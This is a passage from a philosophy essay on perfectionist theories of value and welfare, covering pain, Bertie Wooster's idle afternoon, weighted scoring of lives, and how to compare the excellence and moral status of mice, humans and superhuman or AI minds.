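Perfectionists reject the desire theory, but they can make a similar argument with knowledge and achievement in place of satisfied desires. Their version doesn't need unconscious emotions, because they never thought emotion made knowledge and achievement good. Perfectionists will therefore find this argument harder to resist than desire theorists find Mogensen's. They can still deny that the model really knows anything, or insist on the condition about consciousness.

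That condition is hard for Aristotelians to accept, because they think that growing well is good for an oak. They would do better to reject Mogensen's first premise and say that some things can benefit without deserving moral concern. Broad perfectionists can adopt the condition more easily, but they should explain why experience matters so much if enjoyment doesn't. Perhaps part of what people value in understanding is the conscious experience of seeing why something is true. That is plausible for a theorem, but less so for the many things people know but rarely think about.

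Hurka would drop the notion of "good for", so for him the question is whether unconscious knowledge makes the world better. To deny that it does, he would need a reason other than the complaint that it benefits nobody.

Nonhumanistic perfectionists can avoid the question of whether AI systems can know and achieve, since they think a great proof has value even if no subject achieved or understood it. But they still have to explain what makes the proof great. Terence Tao has said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between fields. Nobody yet knows whether the 17 million lines contain such ideas.

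## Pleasure, pain and the welfare objection

Many people think that nothing can be good for a mind that has no experiences. If they are right, a mind's welfare presumably also depends on whether its experiences are pleasant or painful. Yet perfectionists have traditionally held that how an experience feels has no value in itself. Critics conclude that perfectionism ignores welfare, though they mean different things by this. Some think that perfectionism is about excellence, which isn't the same as what is good for someone. Others accept that it is about what is good for people, but object that it leaves out harmless enjoyment or can't explain why pain is bad.

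### Sumner's distinction

The philosopher L.W. Sumner argues in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) that excellence and welfare are different values. Sobel (2010), in *Sumner on Welfare*, lists the book's aims, which include showing that welfare is subjective and that it has moral primacy. By "subjective" Sumner means that a person's own attitudes or concerns are an essential ingredient of her welfare, though they needn't be the only one. His own theory is that a person's life goes well when she is satisfied with it, provided that she is adequately informed and that the satisfaction is really her own. (He can therefore deny that the cult's happy, ignorant children are doing well.)

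Sumner holds that calling a life excellent means judging it by a standard for lives of that kind, which may leave out the person's own point of view. Someone could look back with pride on having developed all her talents and still wish her life had been more rewarding. That wish makes sense, so an excellent life can't be the same thing as a life that goes well for the person living it.

This argument shows that "excellent" and "good for her" differ in meaning, but excellence could still be one of the things that make a life go well. A person can also wonder whether her pleasures did her any good, and that doesn't refute hedonism. To rule out excellence as a part of welfare, Sumner needs his claim that welfare depends on the person's attitudes, which perfectionists about welfare reject.

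Hurka can accept the distinction without changing his 1993 theory, which is about intrinsic value, not welfare. So Sumner also has to argue that excellence matters less than welfare. He thinks that promoting perfection often has no evident intrinsic value, and that ranking it above welfare would endanger people's autonomy because its standards don't depend on what they care about. He is cautious about this conclusion because he thinks a subjective value may have its own problems. The worry about autonomy applies mainly to people who would impose the ranking on others, and a claim about value doesn't require anyone to do that.

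Hurka doesn't always keep to the distinction. In *The Best Things in Life*, he compares a world of benevolent people with a world of selfish people who have just as much pleasure, because better weather and less disease make up for the missing pleasures of benevolence. Most people would prefer the benevolent world, and Hurka infers that benevolence is good in itself. Kraut objects that Hurka also treats this as showing that benevolence benefits the benevolent person, when it may be good only as the right way to feel about other people. The objection applies equally to knowledge, since people might prefer a world whose inhabitants understand physics without thinking that the understanding makes those inhabitants better off.

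Perfectionists who want to draw conclusions about welfare need a further argument. Bradford, who treats perfectionism as a theory of welfare, defends it on the ground that it unifies human goods, but this leaves open why it should be good for an individual to develop what is characteristic of her species. Kauppinen and Dorsey have each revised the theory to answer this question.

Kauppinen bases perfectionism on the capacities that make a particular person who she is, rather than on human nature. If a guru manipulates someone into valuing obedience, Kauppinen thinks obedience doesn't suit her, because the guru bypassed her reason. How she uses her reason is therefore part of who she is, and success in using it is good for her as an individual, not just as a human being.

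Dorsey asks which of a person's characteristics should determine her good. She is human, but she may also be an omnivore, a philosopher and a baseball fan. He proposes that her good depends on her being a valuer, a being that values things for its own sake. She flourishes as a valuer when her values are coherent, when they are appropriate (if there are facts about what is worth valuing), and when the things she values come about. How they come about makes no difference unless she cares about that too. If she wants to hear the last movement of Beethoven's Ninth and doesn't mind how, she does equally well going to a concert or sitting at home while her husband puts the record on.

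Of these theories, Dorsey's answers Sumner most directly, because it makes a person's attitudes essential to her good. But it also makes knowledge and achievement good for her only if she values them. If the mathematician never cared about her theorem, her thirty years of work were hardly better for her on Dorsey's theory than on a desire theory. Dorsey points out that valuing differs from desiring, and that people can value the wrong things. Even so, he gives up the claim that excellence is good whether or not anyone wants it, which was the reason to think perfectionists had something distinctive to say about her life.

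### An afternoon at the Drones Club

In P.G. Wodehouse's novel *Right Ho, Jeeves*, Bertie Wooster spends a restful afternoon at his club throwing cards into a top hat. Dorsey thinks the afternoon, or at least the pleasure Bertie took in it, was good for him, and that traditional perfectionists can't explain this.

A perfectionist might call the afternoon a game and getting a card into the hat a small achievement. By Hurka's measure it would be a very small one, since the plan has almost no parts. The afternoon would also have been restful and pleasant if most of the cards had missed, so its value to Bertie can't depend much on his success.

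Dorsey considers two other replies, which Kauppinen devised for a different case in *Working Hard and Kicking Back* (2009). Dan Haybron had imagined Angela, a distinguished British diplomat who, at 62, can either retire to Tuscany with her husband or take a last, gruelling post in a crisis. She takes the post, helps to keep the peace for six years, and dies five years after retiring. Haybron thinks early retirement would have been better for her, although the post made fuller use of her abilities. Kauppinen replies that perfectionists should consider her whole life, not only what remains of it. According to the view he calls Star Turn, each important capacity should play the leading part at some point in a life, and the person may choose when. According to Animal Nature, the timing depends on her stage of life, so hard work belongs to her prime, and family and conversation to her later years.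 On either view, Angela has good reason to retire to Tuscany because she has already worked hard for decades.

Kauppinen illustrates the trade-off with three capacities, A, B and C, which he scores from 0 to 100 and weights at 1.5, 1 and 0.8. He adds the weighted scores and subtracts a penalty for imbalance, which is the total distance of the unweighted scores from their average.

| Angela's choice | A | B | C | Weighted total | Penalty | Result |
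|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay a diplomat | 80 | 50 | 20 | 186 | 60 | 126 |
| Retire early | 60 | 50 | 37 | 169.6 | 24 | 145.6 |

(Kauppinen gives 144.6 for early retirement because he adds the distances up to 25.)

The penalty can make people worse off for improving their best capacity when that capacity is the least important one. If Angela were strong in C and below average in A and B, another unit of C would add 0.8 to her total but about 1.33 to the penalty, leaving her worse off even if she lost nothing elsewhere. Kauppinen suggests a milder version that penalises only the scores below the average. This removes the problem, but retirement then scores only slightly higher, at 157.6 to 156.

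This does little to explain why Bertie's afternoon was good for him. Angela will spend her retirement walking, reading and talking to friends, and Kauppinen says this seems good for her partly because she will use abilities she has neglected. Dorsey answers that Bertie uses no such abilities. Bertie may show some social excellence, since he has company at the club, but the afternoon would have done him some good even if he had been alone. Nor is he resting in old age after a working life. He is more like Kauppinen's second Angela, who has taken it easy for decades and who, Kauppinen thinks, would do better to accept the difficult post. Perhaps Bertie should also find something demanding to do, but his afternoon was still good for him.

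Perfectionists who make no claims about welfare can agree that Bertie's afternoon was good for him and add only that it wasn't excellent. But if they also hold that perfection is the only thing with intrinsic value, they must say that his enjoyment added nothing good to the world, which is just as hard to believe. Dorsey's own theory handles the case easily, since Bertie values such afternoons and there is nothing inappropriate about that.

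### Why pain is bad

Pain is a harder problem for perfectionists than idle pleasure, because someone who dismisses the pleasure of card-throwing can't plausibly dismiss agony. The fact that pain stops people from thinking doesn't fully explain why it is bad. Kauppinen observes that a blissful massage might distract someone from astronomy as much as a headache does, yet the headache is much worse for that person.

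If exercising human capacities is good, even pain looks like a benefit. Fletcher, in *A Painful End for Perfectionism?*, points out that a toothache exercises a person's capacity for sensation as much as a massage does. Kraut suggested in 2007 that a sensory system in pain is disordered. Fletcher replies that this fits phantom limb pain, which comes from malfunctioning nerves, but not the pain of an injured leg, which comes from nerves that are working properly. The two can hurt equally and be equally bad. Kraut could call both disordered because both reduce welfare, but that would be circular, since the disorder was supposed to explain why pain is bad.

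*Problems for Perfectionism* treats avoiding pain as a human capacity, so that someone in pain is failing to exercise it. Dorsey objected that this would let trivial capacities back in, such as the capacity to have sex in any season, but Hurka's principles give Bradford a fair answer. The wish to avoid pain explains much of what people do, such as wearing shoes and visiting dentists, while indifference to the seasons explains very little. A perfectionist who relies on the best explanations of behaviour could therefore include the first capacity and leave out the second. But suppose a prisoner tries everything he can to avoid torture, and his captors torture him anyway. He has exercised his capacity for avoiding pain about as fully as anyone could. To explain why the torture is bad for him, Bradford needs to count whether he succeeds in avoiding pain, as well as how fully he exercises the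 capacity.

She did this in 2021 by introducing "malfilment", in which a capacity operates but produces the wrong result. Nearly everyone has the standing goal of feeling good rather than bad. A person in pain is failing to achieve that goal, so her practical reason has produced the wrong result, which makes the pain bad for her. The theory covers the prisoner, and it treats phantom pains and ordinary ones alike. It also implies that pain is good for an ascetic whose goal is to feel bad. Fletcher finds this odd but doesn't press it, because it's hard to know what to think about such a person.

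Fletcher's main objection concerns newborn babies. Brain scans of infants less than a week old show activity much like that of adults in response to the same painful stimuli, and almost everyone believes that pain is bad for them. But newborns don't use practical reason to pursue goals. They may want the pain to stop, in some simple sense, but an unfulfilled want isn't a failure of the capacity to want things. For example, Fletcher hopes every season that Tottenham Hotspur will win the Premier League, and his capacity to desire isn't defective when they don't.

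Bradford could adopt one theory of welfare for infants and another for adults. Fletcher replies that the theory for infants would surely be that pain is bad because of how it feels, and that it would be odd if the feeling stopped mattering as children grew up. Bradford herself has written that the explanation should be the same for everyone. Kauppinen adds that it would be no mercy to remove a suffering person's ability to reason about what to do while leaving the pain unchanged. It's hard to see how a theory that explains the badness of pain in terms of practical reason could account for this.

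Kauppinen looks for the failure in the experience instead. He thinks that some capacities have a formal aim, an end built into how they work, whatever the person's own purposes. Reason, for example, aims at getting things right. He argues that the capacity for unpleasant experience aims at ending that experience. Philosophers of mind disagree about what makes pain unpleasant. Some think that a pain represents damage to the body as bad, while others compare it to a command to stop the damage or the pain itself. Kauppinen argues that on each of these accounts, the capacity's aim is met only when no unpleasant experience remains, and the more intense the pain, the further the person is from meeting it. He also holds that how people feel about things is part of who they are, as their reason is. If flourishing consists in meeting the aims of the capacities that make someone who she is, then pain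 is bad for her in itself. This is true of newborns too, because the aim is built into the experience of pain.

Kauppinen's theory gives an attractive account of grief. When a woman mourns a friend, her grief is good for her in one way, because she is responding correctly to a real loss, and bad for her in another, because she is suffering. Kauppinen can also say that Bertie's enjoyment was good for him, because his theory counts pleasant experience as a success.

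However, the feeling may explain more of pain's badness than the aim does. A device could have an internal alarm signal that drives it to act until the signal stops. The signal seems to have the same self-cancelling aim, but if the device feels nothing, few people will think that things go badly for it while the signal lasts. The unmet aim seems to matter only when something hurts, and then the hurting seems enough to explain why the pain is bad. Kauppinen replies that explanations come at different levels. Breaking a promise is wrong because one promised, and a deeper moral theory explains why promises bind. In the same way, pain is bad because it hurts, and the unmet aim explains why hurting is bad. This is coherent, but hardly anyone wonders why agony is bad, whereas people do sometimes wonder why promises bind. Fletcher thinks perfectionists have offered one level of explanation too many,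 and he seems right, since having a headache isn't a failure in the way that botching a proof is.

### Counting both

A simpler response is that pleasure is good and pain is bad because of how they feel, and that knowledge and achievement are also good. Fletcher warns that this response abandons perfectionism as a complete theory of welfare. Hurka has accepted goods that his 1993 theory left out. In *The Best Things in Life*, he counts pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship among the best things.

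Hurka says that a world containing only intense, mindless pleasures, like that of eating chocolate, would be only somewhat good, while a world of equally intense pain would be very bad. Kraut infers from the first claim that Hurka ranks pleasure below knowledge and achievement. Hurka also thinks that one should reduce one person's pain from 10 to 9 rather than raise another person's pleasure from 9 to 10, and he concludes that pain is worse than equal pleasure is good. Kraut suggests that this choice may instead reflect a duty to relieve suffering, which has no counterpart for pleasure. Examples within a single life avoid this difficulty. Few people would accept an hour of torture for an hour of equally intense pleasure, and that choice involves no duty to relieve anyone else's suffering.

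A pluralist of this kind must decide how much each value counts. Let $P$ be the perfection in a life, $H$ the balance of pleasure over pain, and $w$ the weight of one unit of $H$, so that the life's value is $V = P + wH$. As an invented example, suppose a brilliant, miserable life has $P = 90$ and $H = -40$, while a contented, ordinary life has $P = 30$ and $H = 40$. The last column counts a negative balance twice, following Hurka's view about pain.

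| Weight $w$ | Contented life | Brilliant life | Brilliant life, pain counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 | 80 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 10 |

If pleasure and pain count equally, the brilliant life is better whenever $w$ is below 0.75. If pain counts double, the threshold falls to 0.5. Boredom is different from misery, so the mathematician who spent thirty joyless years might have $P = 90$ and $H = 0$. Her life is better than the contented one for any $w$ below 1.5. A pluralist can therefore admire her life more than the ordinary one and still think the ordinary life is better than a tormented genius's.

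If $V$ measures welfare, a pluralist who sets $w$ at 0.25 must say that the tormented genius's life was twice as good *for her* as a contented life would have been, or nearly twice as good if pain counts double. Sumner would find that incredible, and so would many non-subjectivists. If $V$ measures overall value, the pluralist can say that her life contained more that was worth having in the world but was worse for her. This is easier to believe and preserves Sumner's distinction, though it leaves open which life she had more reason to choose.

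Pluralists lose the single explanation of all human goods that Bradford thought was perfectionism's great advantage. The loss may not be large if von Kriegstein is right that perfectionists fitted the explanation to the goods. Pluralists also have no principle that fixes $w$. They can't derive it from human nature or from how a pain feels, and must rely on judgements about cases like these, on which people differ. And since the formula is a sum, enough pleasure can make up for having no perfection at all. With $w$ at 0.75, a life of nothing but card-throwing would equal the mathematician's if its balance of pleasure reached 120.

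These drawbacks are worth accepting, because the alternatives are worse. Anyone who thinks that welfare is only the development and exercise of capacities gets both Bertie and the newborn wrong, and anyone who thinks that perfection is the only intrinsic good has to treat agony as bad only because of what it prevents. Bradford's theory of pain covers most adults but not infants. Kauppinen's covers everyone, but it relies on a notion of failure that has little to do with excellence. Dorsey answers Sumner by making excellence good only for people who value it. The objection that perfectionism ignores welfare has little force against the more modest broad perfectionist, who says that knowledge and achievement are among the things worth having. She can still neglect welfare by giving it too little weight. With $w$ at 0.05, the miserable life scores 88 and the contented one 32, and the misery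 barely affects the score.

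## Comparing minds of different kinds

A perfectionist who gives the mathematician's life 90 points for perfection ought to say what the maximum score is. The maximum hardly matters when she compares human lives with each other, but it matters a great deal when she compares a human being with a mouse, or with a mind far more capable than ours.

### A mouse, a human and a superhuman mind

Suppose a mouse has 9 of the 10 points for excellence possible for a mouse, a human being has 60 of a possible 100, and a superhuman mind has 300 of a possible 1,000. A species-relative standard measures how well each being does as a member of its own kind, by its share of the points possible for that kind. A species-neutral standard uses one scale of excellence for every being and compares the number of points each has.

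| Mind | Highest possible for its kind | Species-relative score | Species-neutral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Human | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Superhuman mind | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |

The relative standard ranks the mouse first and the superhuman mind last, and the neutral standard reverses the order. Aristotle used both standards. He judged people as human beings in his function argument, but he placed humans and gods on one scale when he praised the divine intellect.

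On the relative standard, a mouse that forages well and raises several litters is doing better than most people, because few people get near 90% of what a human being can achieve. This is hard to believe as a measure of how much excellence a life contains. The mathematician may have used only part of her ability, but she understood more than any mouse. The relative standard also makes a being's score depend on abilities it isn't using. If engineers doubled the superhuman mind's capacity to 2,000 points, its score would drop from 30% to 15%, even though it would still know everything it knew before. If they cut its capacity to 333 points, its score would rise to about 90%, the same as the mouse's.

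The neutral standard avoids these results, but anyone who uses it to rank humans above mice must also accept how it ranks humans against each other. If 60 points are better than 9 because they are more, then 70 are better than 60, and someone who makes the most of modest gifts and reaches 50 ranks below a lazy genius who reaches 60. The relative standard ranks people in the same order, since all humans share a maximum of 100, but it ranks them only as examples of a human being. On the neutral standard, two people differ in the same way as a person and a mouse, only by less. I suspect many people who readily rank humans above mice would dislike this.

 

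A neutral scale also needs a list of excellences that suits every mind. Gilabert suggests that people might have reason to give themselves the night vision of cats or the sonar of dolphins, which implies that these capacities are valuable even though humans lack them. He drops the idea of human nature and holds that a capacity matters because it is valuable and the individual has it. A perfectionist who agrees should probably give the mouse some points for its sense of smell. Hurka's rule for scoring organised beliefs gives none for smell. The rule would work for any mind with beliefs, but it favours something humans are good at. A superhuman mind may also have excellences that nobody has thought to list.

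### Well-being and fortune

A dog that spends its days eating, sleeping and chasing balls has a low level of well-being compared with most people. A person who could do no more than the dog would be in a terrible condition, yet hardly anyone feels sorry for the dog. Jeff McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, explains this by distinguishing a being's level of well-being from what he calls its fortune, which is how that level compares with a standard suited to the being. Well-being is then species-neutral, while fortune is relative. So the mouse can be more fortunate than most people without having a better life than they have, which makes the relative standard seem much less odd. (McMahan repeats a story that the philosopher J.M.E. McTaggart, if he found his cat asleep in his favourite armchair, would leave it there out of pity for its misfortune in being a cat.)

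McMahan objects to judging a being's fortune by the standard of its species, as most people would. On this view, which he calls the Species Norm Account, a being is unfortunate if its well-being falls far below the levels that its species' normal capacities make possible. He gives the example of the Superchimp, a chimpanzee genetically engineered to have a mind like that of a ten-year-old child. After some years, brain damage reduces it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. It has clearly suffered a misfortune, but it is not unfortunate by the norms of its species. The account also implies, strangely, that if Superchimps bred until they outnumbered ordinary chimpanzees, the species norm would rise and the ordinary ones would become unfortunate, although nothing in their lives had changed.

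McMahan prefers to compare a being's well-being with the highest level its own capacities have ever made possible, or would have made possible if it had developed its native potential. Some invented figures show how much difference this makes, even among beings with the same well-being.

| Being, with well-being of 18 | Species norm | Own highest potential | Share of species norm | Share of own potential |
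|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chimpanzee | 20 | 20 | 90% | 90% |
| Superchimp after brain damage | 20 | 50 | 90% | 36% |
| Gifted adult after a severe stroke | 100 | 100 | 18% | 18% |
| Adult with a severe cognitive disability from birth | 100 | 20 | 18% | 90% |

McMahan's controversial verdict concerns adults whose disabilities are so severe that they hardly respond to others. The Species Norm Account implies that these adults are terribly unfortunate, but on McMahan's account they need not be, as long as their lives are good relative to what was ever possible for them. He knows that this conflicts with common opinion, and he apologises in advance to their families.

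McMahan also raises objections to his account that he can't fully answer. In one, two babies lie in adjacent cots, and neither will ever develop further. One has suffered brain damage, and the other never had the potential to develop. McMahan's account implies that only the baby with brain damage is unfortunate, which seems arbitrary. He replies that if doctors could help only one of them, it would seem more important to repair the damaged brain than to enlarge the other one, but many people would choose at random.

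Potential is also hard to define. If surgeons could enlarge any brain, every person and every mouse might have the potential for a far better life, and so count as unfortunate. McMahan wants to include only the potential already present in an individual's brain, but he admits he can't say exactly where that potential ends. There may be no right figure to replace the 1,000 for a mind whose makers can keep adding to it.

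A person's fortune can also depend on comparisons with others. McMahan describes someone who wakes up to find that everyone else has become far more intelligent overnight. She would be unfortunate, partly because she would have trouble competing or making friends, and partly because she measures herself against these people. But if she lived in an isolated colony on a distant planet and heard that everyone on Earth had changed in this way, she would have little reason to think she had become unfortunate. McMahan also observes that people don't think themselves unfortunate for not being gods. By this reasoning, the mere existence of minds that score 300 doesn't make a person who scores 60 any less fortunate.

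In *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, Grau argues that McMahan should accept species as a legitimate basis for comparison, since he already allows comparisons with other people. McMahan answers that the comparison depends on identifying with a group, which people with the most severe disabilities can't do. But when he explains why ordinary chimpanzees wouldn't be unfortunate among Superchimps, he says that we don't identify them with Superchimps either. Families do identify their disabled relatives with other human beings, and if identification by others counts, Grau's proposal looks reasonable.

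The philosopher Peter Vallentyne has used a similar idea of fortune to avoid the conclusion that equality requires enormous transfers of resources from humans to mice. A fulfilled mouse needs no help because it is already doing well for a mouse. The idea is less helpful when a mouse is doing badly, because one extra point of well-being raises the mouse's fortune by ten percentage points, while a human would need ten points for the same gain.

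### Neanderthals and valuers

In *Prudential Perfectionism*, Dorsey (2024) argues that perfectionists shouldn't judge people as members of a species. He starts from the bare claim that the good for any being is to flourish as the sort of being it is. But everyone belongs to many sorts, so perfectionists have to choose which one settles what is good for a being. Dorsey calls this the central axiological category, and he thinks Aristotle and Hurka simply stipulated that it was *human*.

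Suppose the Neanderthals never died out. They can't interbreed with *Homo sapiens*, but the two species trade, live in the same societies and form lifelong friendships, and they don't differ significantly in intellect or language. If species is the central category, a Neanderthal does well by developing Neanderthal nature and her human neighbour does well by developing human nature, so what is good for one is fundamentally different from what is good for the other. Dorsey calls this absurd. Their species might matter when they choose a partner, but it can't make such a difference to what is good for them.

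Dorsey adds an example from within our own species. Someone could claim that nomads flourish through travel and small mobile communities, that settled people flourish through security and roots, and that the two groups therefore have fundamentally different goods. Dorsey doesn't believe this, but he asks why it is any more arbitrary than dividing humans from Neanderthals. Replying that nomadic and settled lives are two ways of fulfilling human nature assumes that a nomad needs to fulfil human nature rather than nomadic nature. Saying that being human is more fundamental than being a nomad doesn't help either, unless it is more fundamental to what is good for people, which is the point in dispute.

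A defender of Hurka's 1993 theory can accept much of this, because Dorsey's Neanderthals have the living body and both kinds of rationality that Hurka counts as human nature. Knowledge, achievement and the other things that are good for us would therefore be good for them too. But on this defence, species membership plays no part in explaining why these things are good, since knowledge is good for Neanderthals and humans alike because they are rational.

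In his reading of T.H. Green, David Brink proposes that the central category is *rational being* or *responsible agent*. Dorsey thinks this improves on *human* but doubts that it is the right category for a theory of well-being. The ability to deliberate and control one's desires helps explain why people are responsible for what they do, but it isn't obvious why it should determine what is good for them.

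Dorsey prefers *valuer*, by which he means someone who values things as part of her own good. Someone might value her career in this way, whereas she would normally value the *Mona Lisa* for its beauty. He argues that since this kind of valuing already concerns a person's own good, it is unsurprising that it should help determine what that good is. He also argues that what is good for someone should have some connection with what she could care about. He quotes Peter Railton, who thought it "intolerably alienated" to suppose that a person's good might fail to engage her even if she were rational and aware. This second argument will persuade people who already agree with Sumner that welfare depends on a person's attitudes, but traditional perfectionists deny that and can reasonably ask for a further argument.

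On this view, the Neanderthal, an intelligent alien and a superhuman mind would all be valuers, as most human adults are. An AI system would be one too, if it really valued things as part of its own good and didn't merely pursue goals that people had given it. These beings might lead very different lives, because what is good for each of them depends on what it values. Friendship could still be good for humans even if a superhuman mind cared only about geometry.

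Dorsey's theory doesn't settle whether a human being or a superhuman mind is better off. On this theory, a valuer whose values are in order flourishes to the extent that the things it values come about. Suppose that a human being values ten things equally and gets six of them, while a superhuman mind values a thousand equally and gets three hundred. If "extent" means the share of its values that come about, the human is doing twice as well, and a being with one modest wish that comes true does better than both. If it means the number, the superhuman mind is doing fifty times as well as the human. So we still have to choose between relative and neutral standards when we compare valuers.

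Dorsey thinks cats aren't valuers, and he leaves open which category determines their good. It might be *predator*, *domestic animal* or *being that can feel pleasure*, but he thinks perfectionists were never entitled to assume it was *cat*. He says much the same about infants and about people whose cognitive disabilities prevent them from valuing anything. A baby, for instance, might count as a developing valuer. This seems right about babies, since it would be odd to judge them by adult standards. But it also means that a woman and her severely disabled sister may have fundamentally different goods, which is the same result Dorsey found absurd for the Neanderthals. His best answer is that the sisters have different minds, whereas the Neanderthal and her neighbour differ only in biology.

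### Excellence, welfare and moral status

People who call one mind "higher" than another can be ranking them by excellence, by how good their lives are, or by moral status, which is how much a being's interests count for its own sake, as distinct from how large those interests are. Suppose a mathematician has achieved more than her brother, a contented postman. His life may still be better for him than hers is for her, and if they both break a leg, nobody thinks her achievements entitle her to treatment first.

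These rankings can also differ between kinds of mind. A superhuman mind with 300 points for excellence might be wretched and have a worse life than a happy human. This would leave open whether its pain mattered more than equal human pain. McMahan closely links the rankings when he writes that higher beings may have lives more worth living than lower beings can have, and that beyond some threshold they also have an inherent worth that lower beings lack. Someone could accept his claim about their lives but reject the one about their worth.

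Status is especially easy to confuse with the size of a being's interests. If a mouse and a woman were drowning, most people would save the woman. This doesn't show that she has higher status, because she probably has more to lose, such as decades of work and friendship. Peter Singer can agree that we should save her, although he thinks similar interests count equally whoever has them, a view Shelly Kagan calls unitarianism.

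In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan thinks that animals count morally but have a lower status than people, so an animal's interests count for less even when the same amount of well-being is at stake. He bases status on psychological capacities such as autonomy, not on species, and most animals have less of these capacities than most people do.

Part of the appeal of Kagan's view comes from examples of equal pain. If a mouse and a person had equally painful toothaches, stopping the person's would seem more important. But a toothache also keeps a person from working, talking to friends and enjoying dinner, and it would disrupt less in a mouse's life. If the pain lasted only a second and interfered with nothing, it would be harder to say why it should matter more in a person.

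Kagan also argues from fairness in distribution. Many philosophers think that benefiting those who are worse off matters more. Mice and frogs seem far worse off than nearly all people, so if their interests counted fully, we would have to give their needs great priority over our own. Kagan finds this incredible and concludes that their status must be lower. Unitarians can avoid this conclusion in other ways, including Vallentyne's, which is to judge who is worse off by fortune instead of well-being. *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (2020), a review essay on Kagan's book, disputes his premises that unitarianism demands too much and that moral standing ultimately rests on agency.

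If status rises with autonomy, there is no obvious reason for it to stop rising at the human level. A superhuman mind would presumably outrank us, and a very autonomous person would outrank a less autonomous one. Kagan takes the possibility of superior beings seriously, but he thinks a workable morality would use a few broad levels of status and put people on the same one. This protects human equality only as a useful approximation, and many people think equality is more than that.

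### Thresholds

Rawls suggested how people could be exactly equal even though the capacity that makes them equal varies. All the points inside a circle are equally inside it, although some are nearer the centre. He called this a range property. If status depends on having *enough* capacity for moral agency, then everyone who has enough has the same status. The human being with 60 points and the superhuman mind with 300 could then both be persons, with equal status. The neutral ranking by excellence might be correct and still have no effect on how much anyone's interests count.

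It is hard to explain why a small difference in capacity should matter so much at the threshold when huge differences above it don't matter at all. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, makes a similar complaint about absolute prohibitions. The mildest act of torture is only trivially worse than some act that falls just short of torture, so it would be arbitrary if the torture could never be justified and the other act sometimes could. Yet McMahan himself has defended a threshold for persons. He can reply that self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons, though they evolved gradually, are now different in kind from anything animals have. This reply is more convincing for some animals than for others.

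A threshold high enough to exclude chimpanzees also excludes some human beings. McMahan points out that most people would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life. Nobody proposes killing a severely disabled person whose capacities are no higher than the chimpanzee's, even to save several lives, and McMahan thinks no one has shown how to reconcile these attitudes. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay denies that status depends on capacities in this way. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* explains that she takes a relational view of humanity and holds that people with severe cognitive disabilities have full human worth. Relationships explain some of what parents owe to a disabled child, but they less easily explain why a disabled child with no living relatives should count just as much.

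Some philosophers think the conviction that people with cognitive disabilities are our equals needs no further support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, others reply that even firm convictions about moral status are open to scrutiny, especially if they conflict with other deep convictions, and Singer gives convictions about moral status no presumptive weight.

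Perfectionists don't have to resolve this dispute, but they have to avoid making it worse. Hurka's 1993 book allows for additional norms for treating individuals he calls "almost-human", a label Gilabert finds distasteful and unnecessary. Gilabert bases dignity on a varied set of valuable capacities, so someone who lacks one may have dignity because of others. A perfectionist can also say that a person has achieved very little but that her interests count as much as anyone's, because ranking people by excellence doesn't imply ranking them by status.

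### Status above persons

McMahan asks what would follow if genetic enhancement produced "supra-persons", whose minds exceeded ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. Suppose everyone agrees that killing one innocent person is permissible only when necessary to save about a thousand other innocent people from being wrongfully killed. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 900 supra-persons would justify killing one of us, and that killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 of us. But he also supposes that supra-persons would live longer and have a greater capacity for well-being. They would then lose more by dying, so his figures might reflect that greater loss rather than a higher moral status.

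Allen Buchanan thinks that enhancement wouldn't raise anyone's moral status. Someone who became much better at practical reasoning would be an enhanced person, not a new kind of being that ranked above persons. People already differ a good deal in the capacities that make them persons, and we still regard them as equals.

McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about increases in our existing capacities, but he thinks enhancement might produce new ones, as self-consciousness once emerged from simpler capacities in animals. Perhaps supra-persons would have a kind of free will that many people wrongly believe humans have. Or perhaps they could feel another being's experiences directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which would be a better basis for morality than empathy. He calls the idea that there is only one threshold, with every human safely above it, "too congenial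 to be true". That is a fair reason for suspicion, though he concedes that his speculations prove nothing. Neither capacity is simply a greater amount of knowledge or achievement, so a high score for excellence wouldn't by itself give a supra-person higher status.

In 2013 Nicholas Agar argued that higher moral status is possible even if we can't describe what would confer it, since beings without our capacities couldn't have described ours. He concluded that creating beings with higher status would be wrong, because it might then be permissible to sacrifice ordinary people for the new beings' sake. Thomas Douglas agreed that Buchanan's case against higher status fails, but questioned the moral objection. He argued that even if ordinary people lost some protection against being permissibly harmed, the new beings would have more, so the overall distribution of protection needn't be worse.

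In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel describes three ways a being might matter more than a human. It might have much more of something that already matters, such as happiness, rationality or the ability to flourish in friendship and creative work. Schwitzgebel sees the same obstacle here as Buchanan. We don't give more moral weight to people who feel more intensely or reason better, so there is plausibly a level that is good enough for full status. A superhuman being might overcome this obstacle by having so much more of what matters that it differs from us in kind. Or it might have equal status but interests so large that they deserve more weight in practice.

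A different kind of mind might have a valuable capacity that humans can't conceive of, just as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. Someone who thinks that moral status depends on a single capacity, such as the capacity for pleasure, can rule this out. But pluralists think that status depends on several capacities, and Schwitzgebel says they have no clear reason to believe humans have all of them. His argument shows that a status higher than ours is conceivable, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect one.

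The remaining possibility is that we wouldn't know how many subjects to count. Schwitzgebel imagines a being that can split into a hundred copies and then merge them again. He thinks there may be no determinate answer to whether it is one person, a hundred or something in between, and that different answers may suit different purposes. Perfectionists would face a similar problem in counting excellence. If the superhuman mind with 300 points split into a hundred copies, all with the same knowledge, they would have to decide whether the copies had 300 points between them or 30,000.

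## Adding up excellence across lives

Perfectionists who agree on how much perfection each life contains can still disagree about which of two worlds is better. One might prefer a world with a single genius and many people who achieve little, while another might prefer a world in which everyone achieves a fair amount. To compare the worlds, they also need a rule for combining the perfection of different lives. The rule they choose strongly affects whether they should want superior minds to replace us.

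### One goal for everyone

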